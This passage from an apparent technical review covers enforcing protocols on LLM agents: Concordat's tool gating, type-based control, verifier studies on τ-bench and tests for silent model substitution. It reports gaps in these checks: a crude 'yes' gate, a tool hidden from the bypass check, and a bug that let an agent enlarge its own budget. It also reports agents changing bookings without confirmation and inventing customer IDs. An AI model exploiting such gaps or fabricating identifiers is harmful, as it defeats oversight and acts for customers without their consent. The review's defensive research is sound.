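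ZipperGen belongs to research on choreographic programming, in which a translator derives each participant's program from a single description of the whole system. The central difficulty, called knowledge of choice, is ensuring that every participant whose behaviour depends on a decision learns its outcome. Ordinary bisimulation fits poorly here because a participant that has not yet learned the outcome still has several alternatives open after the decider has chosen one. In *Choreographic Programming*, Acclavio, Manara and colleagues (2026) therefore extend bisimulation to a one-sided relation between the global description and the local programs.

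ZipperGen's language has no construct for the kind of choice a lock needs, where the winner depends on whose request arrives first. In *Mech*, Qin, Peressotti and Montesi (2026) formalised such choices in Lean and found that the rules sketched in the standard textbook could deadlock and did not match the behaviour of the generated programs. They replaced the rules and proved the new ones correct, in a development of more than 40,000 lines. Mech's messages are joint steps, as in LOTOS. A successor, *Nyarlathotep* (Qin, Peressotti and Montesi, 2026), adds message queues. Its main example is a reusable lock for two clients. The server accepts the first request it receives, works with that client, rejects the other and starts again. The theorem guarantees that the generated programs never deadlock, but when both requests are waiting, either can win. One client could therefore lose every round,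 just as one agent could wait forever in the two-lock system with a common order.

### Concordat: withholding tools

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces a protocol on a single agent by changing which tools the model can choose. A developer marks each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the state it leads to. In a refund example, the agent must verify the customer's identity, then propose a refund, then wait for a person to approve it. At each turn, the software shows the model only the tools that the current state allows. If the model calls another tool anyway, the software returns an error and does not run the tool. When the developer defines the protocol, *Concordat* also checks that a final state is reachable from every state.

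Developers often build a specialised agent by extending an existing one, its parent. Concordat rejects the new agent if it could bypass the parent's protocol. The check goes through the new agent's possible steps and tracks which states the parent could be in, ignoring actions the parent lacks. If the new agent reaches one of the parent's states when the parent could not be there, the check fails. Suppose a developer adds a tool `instant_refund` that leads directly from the start to the state `refunded`. The check ignores this action because the parent lacks it, so the parent could only be at its start. Concordat therefore rejects the new agent and prints the skipped steps.

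This check is trace inclusion after hiding the new actions. Like other one-way comparisons, it does not require the new agent to offer everything the parent offers. It also relies on the names of states and actions. A new tool `pay_bonus` that sends money and leaves the agent in its starting state would pass, because the check hides the payment and the state does not change, so someone still has to review what each new tool does.

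Concordat also limits tokens and tool calls. When an agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first one's, so an agent cannot escape its limit by starting others. A bug in an early version let an agent increase its own allowance by handing over a negative amount. Enforcement software needs verification as much as any other part of the system, but Concordat has only tests, with no machine-checked proof.

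Sikaroudi tested the system on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi instructed the customers to object the first time the agent asked for confirmation, for example by telling it to stop asking and get on with it. In the Concordat version, the tools for changing bookings were available only after a customer message that contained "yes" or a close variant.

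| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros were certain in advance because the measurement and the software used the same definition of a confirmation. That definition is so crude that a customer who writes "yes, but not that one" unlocks the tools. The standard agent's failures are more informative. It never broke the rule with cooperative customers, so a test without pressure would have missed the problem. In the first run with Haiku, the benchmark still gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected.

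### Replacing the agent

An enforced protocol lets an agent be replaced without redoing a safety proof. Let $A$ be the agent, $S$ the enforcement software and $G$ the list of all gates through which the agent can have an effect. In `A |[G]| S`, an action at one of these gates happens only if $S$ takes part, so every sequence of these actions is one that $S$ could perform. If no sequence of $S$ contains a payment before its approval, no agent that replaces $A$ can produce one. The new agent need not resemble the old one, whereas a replacement justified by congruence must be equivalent to the part it replaces.

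The argument still depends on the earlier premises about labels, tools and routes around the gates, so a developer who changes the tools along with the model has to recheck the parts of the proof that concern the tools.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that act by writing programs. The model must write in Haskell, where a program's type records what effects it can have. The software runs a program only after the type checker confirms that its effects stay within those the developer allowed. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may include only entries from a trusted database. The developer gives these entries a type whose values only the database function can create, so the agent can sort and filter entries but cannot invent one. The guarantee holds whatever program the model writes, so it also holds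 if the model is replaced by another. A program may also start further agents, which face the same restrictions or stricter ones.

These guarantees do not extend to progress. As with simulation, an agent that does nothing passes, so every safety guarantee of this kind still holds when a developer replaces a capable agent with a useless one. The software can at most ensure that a run ends. For example, Concordat stops an agent that has used up its allowance, but the customer may still be waiting for a refund.

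Replacing an agent can also change its behaviour in ways the protocol permits. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two language models bid in the same sealed auction, 30 times each. Under the auction's rules, every bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although its bids were usually close. The item went to the right bidder every time. Software can enforce the rules that create this incentive, but it could not make the second model bid the item's exact worth, because a bid of a different amount is also a valid message.

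### The verifier tax

When software blocks an action, the agent has to find a permitted way to complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents manage this. They ran two small open models on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, three times each, with and without a verifier that could reject actions. In their best-known result, the verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The table compares an agent without a verifier to one whose verifier knew the company's policy.

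| Model and domain | Correct, no verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe success were as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. Agents with a verifier and its accompanying planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without them. Rejections had a small effect on success. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with a rejection but no tool errors, compared with 21.3% in runs with neither.

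The 94% figure comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and counts individual proposals. In that setting, about 21% of tasks ended in a correct result with a violation along the way, so many violations got past the verifier. This was possible because the verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, rather than ordinary code. The software also let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row, though this happened in only 28 runs.

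Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail were invented customer or order numbers. In one case a customer declined to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's database accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A language model that reads the proposed call may not notice that nobody supplied the name. Ordinary code can compare each identifier with the results of earlier tool calls and reject any that does not appear there. Sah and colleagues recommend such a check, and a proof about the check could apply to any agent.

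Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but they rate the evidence for it as very uncertain because it rests on a single, unreplicated study. Results from a different kind of enforcement are more encouraging. In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) compile a written protocol into software that checks an agent's outputs before other steps can use them and blocks sensitive tools until the required confirmation has occurred. They tested it on a later version of the same benchmark. Each entry gives the rate without XFlow and then with it.

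| Model and domain | Tasks solved | Rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 65.5% to 63.2% | 96.5% to 100.0% | 63.2% to 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 61.2% to 62.0% | 91.8% to 100.0% | 56.2% to 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 56.1% to 56.1% | 77.2% to 82.5% | 43.3% to 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 87.6% to 85.8% | 95.6% to 99.1% | 83.7% to 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 81.6% to 85.7% | 87.8% to 93.9% | 71.6% to 80.4% |
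| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 99.1% to 100.0% | 63.7% to 100.0% | 63.1% to 100.0% |

Enforcement lowered task success by at most 2.3 points here, and the share of tasks done both correctly and by the rules never fell. Qwen3.5-9B is about as large as GLM-4-9B, so model size does not explain the contrast with Sah and colleagues' results. The two studies count violations differently, and Qwen already solved about half the tasks within the rules without enforcement. An agent that can usually make progress with permitted actions loses little when software blocks the rest. Rule compliance stayed below 100% in three rows, so the protocols did not enforce everything in the written policies.

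An agent's instructions also affect what it does after a refusal. Haiku with Concordat failed 13 task-runs that the standard agent passed, and in 11 of them it gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needed a clear "yes" and ask again. In the later test with GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. The two tests used different models, so the added sentences may not be the reason for the change.

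### Comparing two versions

Progress and other unenforced behaviour have to be measured again after each change. The usual approach is to run the old and new versions equally often and compare their failure rates. Let $p_1$ be the old rate, $p_2$ the new one and $\bar p$ their average. A test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the change from $p_1$ to $p_2$, needs about

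$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs of each version.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each version, and the test still misses one in five such doublings. If a long record has established the old rate at 1%, about 980 runs of the new version are enough. False alarms add up when updates are frequent. A developer who tests twelve harmless updates a year at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

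Running both versions on the same tasks often makes the comparison more precise, because only tasks that one passes and the other fails reveal a difference. With Haiku, 13 task-runs succeeded only with the standard agent and 6 only with Concordat. Sikaroudi reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show the two agents are equally good, since an approximate 95% interval runs from a gain of 1 percentage point with Concordat to a loss of 12. To claim that a new version is at most slightly worse, a tester should choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and collect enough runs for the whole interval to lie within it.

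### Changes that nobody announces

Developers can retest after a change only if they know about it. Many use models through another company's interface, which returns text under a fixed model name without any information about what produced it. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect changes. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to its weights. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one of the two then appears.

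The method sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. To check for a change later, it sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely answers to a prompt, three answers agree with probability 1/4, so all five prompts would show such agreement by chance only about once in a thousand checks. In laboratory tests, the method often detected even a single step of additional training.

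Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public log confirmed one change, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters now went to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per service per year. An alarm does not show whether the change matters, since either a new graphics chip or a new model might trigger it. The method also fails when a service hides the first tokens of its output, as some reasoning models do.

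A provider might also answer only some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that needs the weights of the advertised model, so it works only for open models. The tester runs that model on each answer and computes how surprising the answer is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model assigns to the answer's $t$-th token, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of this quantity if the model had chosen the token itself. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together. The test therefore picks the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers with $z$ above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

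With 200 requests, the test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method. When that method had to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions on which *API-TAIL* compared the two. But with default settings and longer answers, the new test never detected a 10% share of the previous Qwen release when that release came from the developer's own platform.

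Even a small undetected share of substituted runs can matter. If the advertised model fails in 1% of runs and a substitute that handles a tenth of the runs fails in 20%, the overall failure rate is 2.9%. These tests also miss changes on the user's own side, because they send fresh prompts directly to the model without loading the agent's instructions, tools or stored notes. Those are ordinary files, so the deployment's software can record a new version whenever one of them changes. An agent that writes notes after every task would get a new version each time, far too often to repeat 2,300 test runs for each version.
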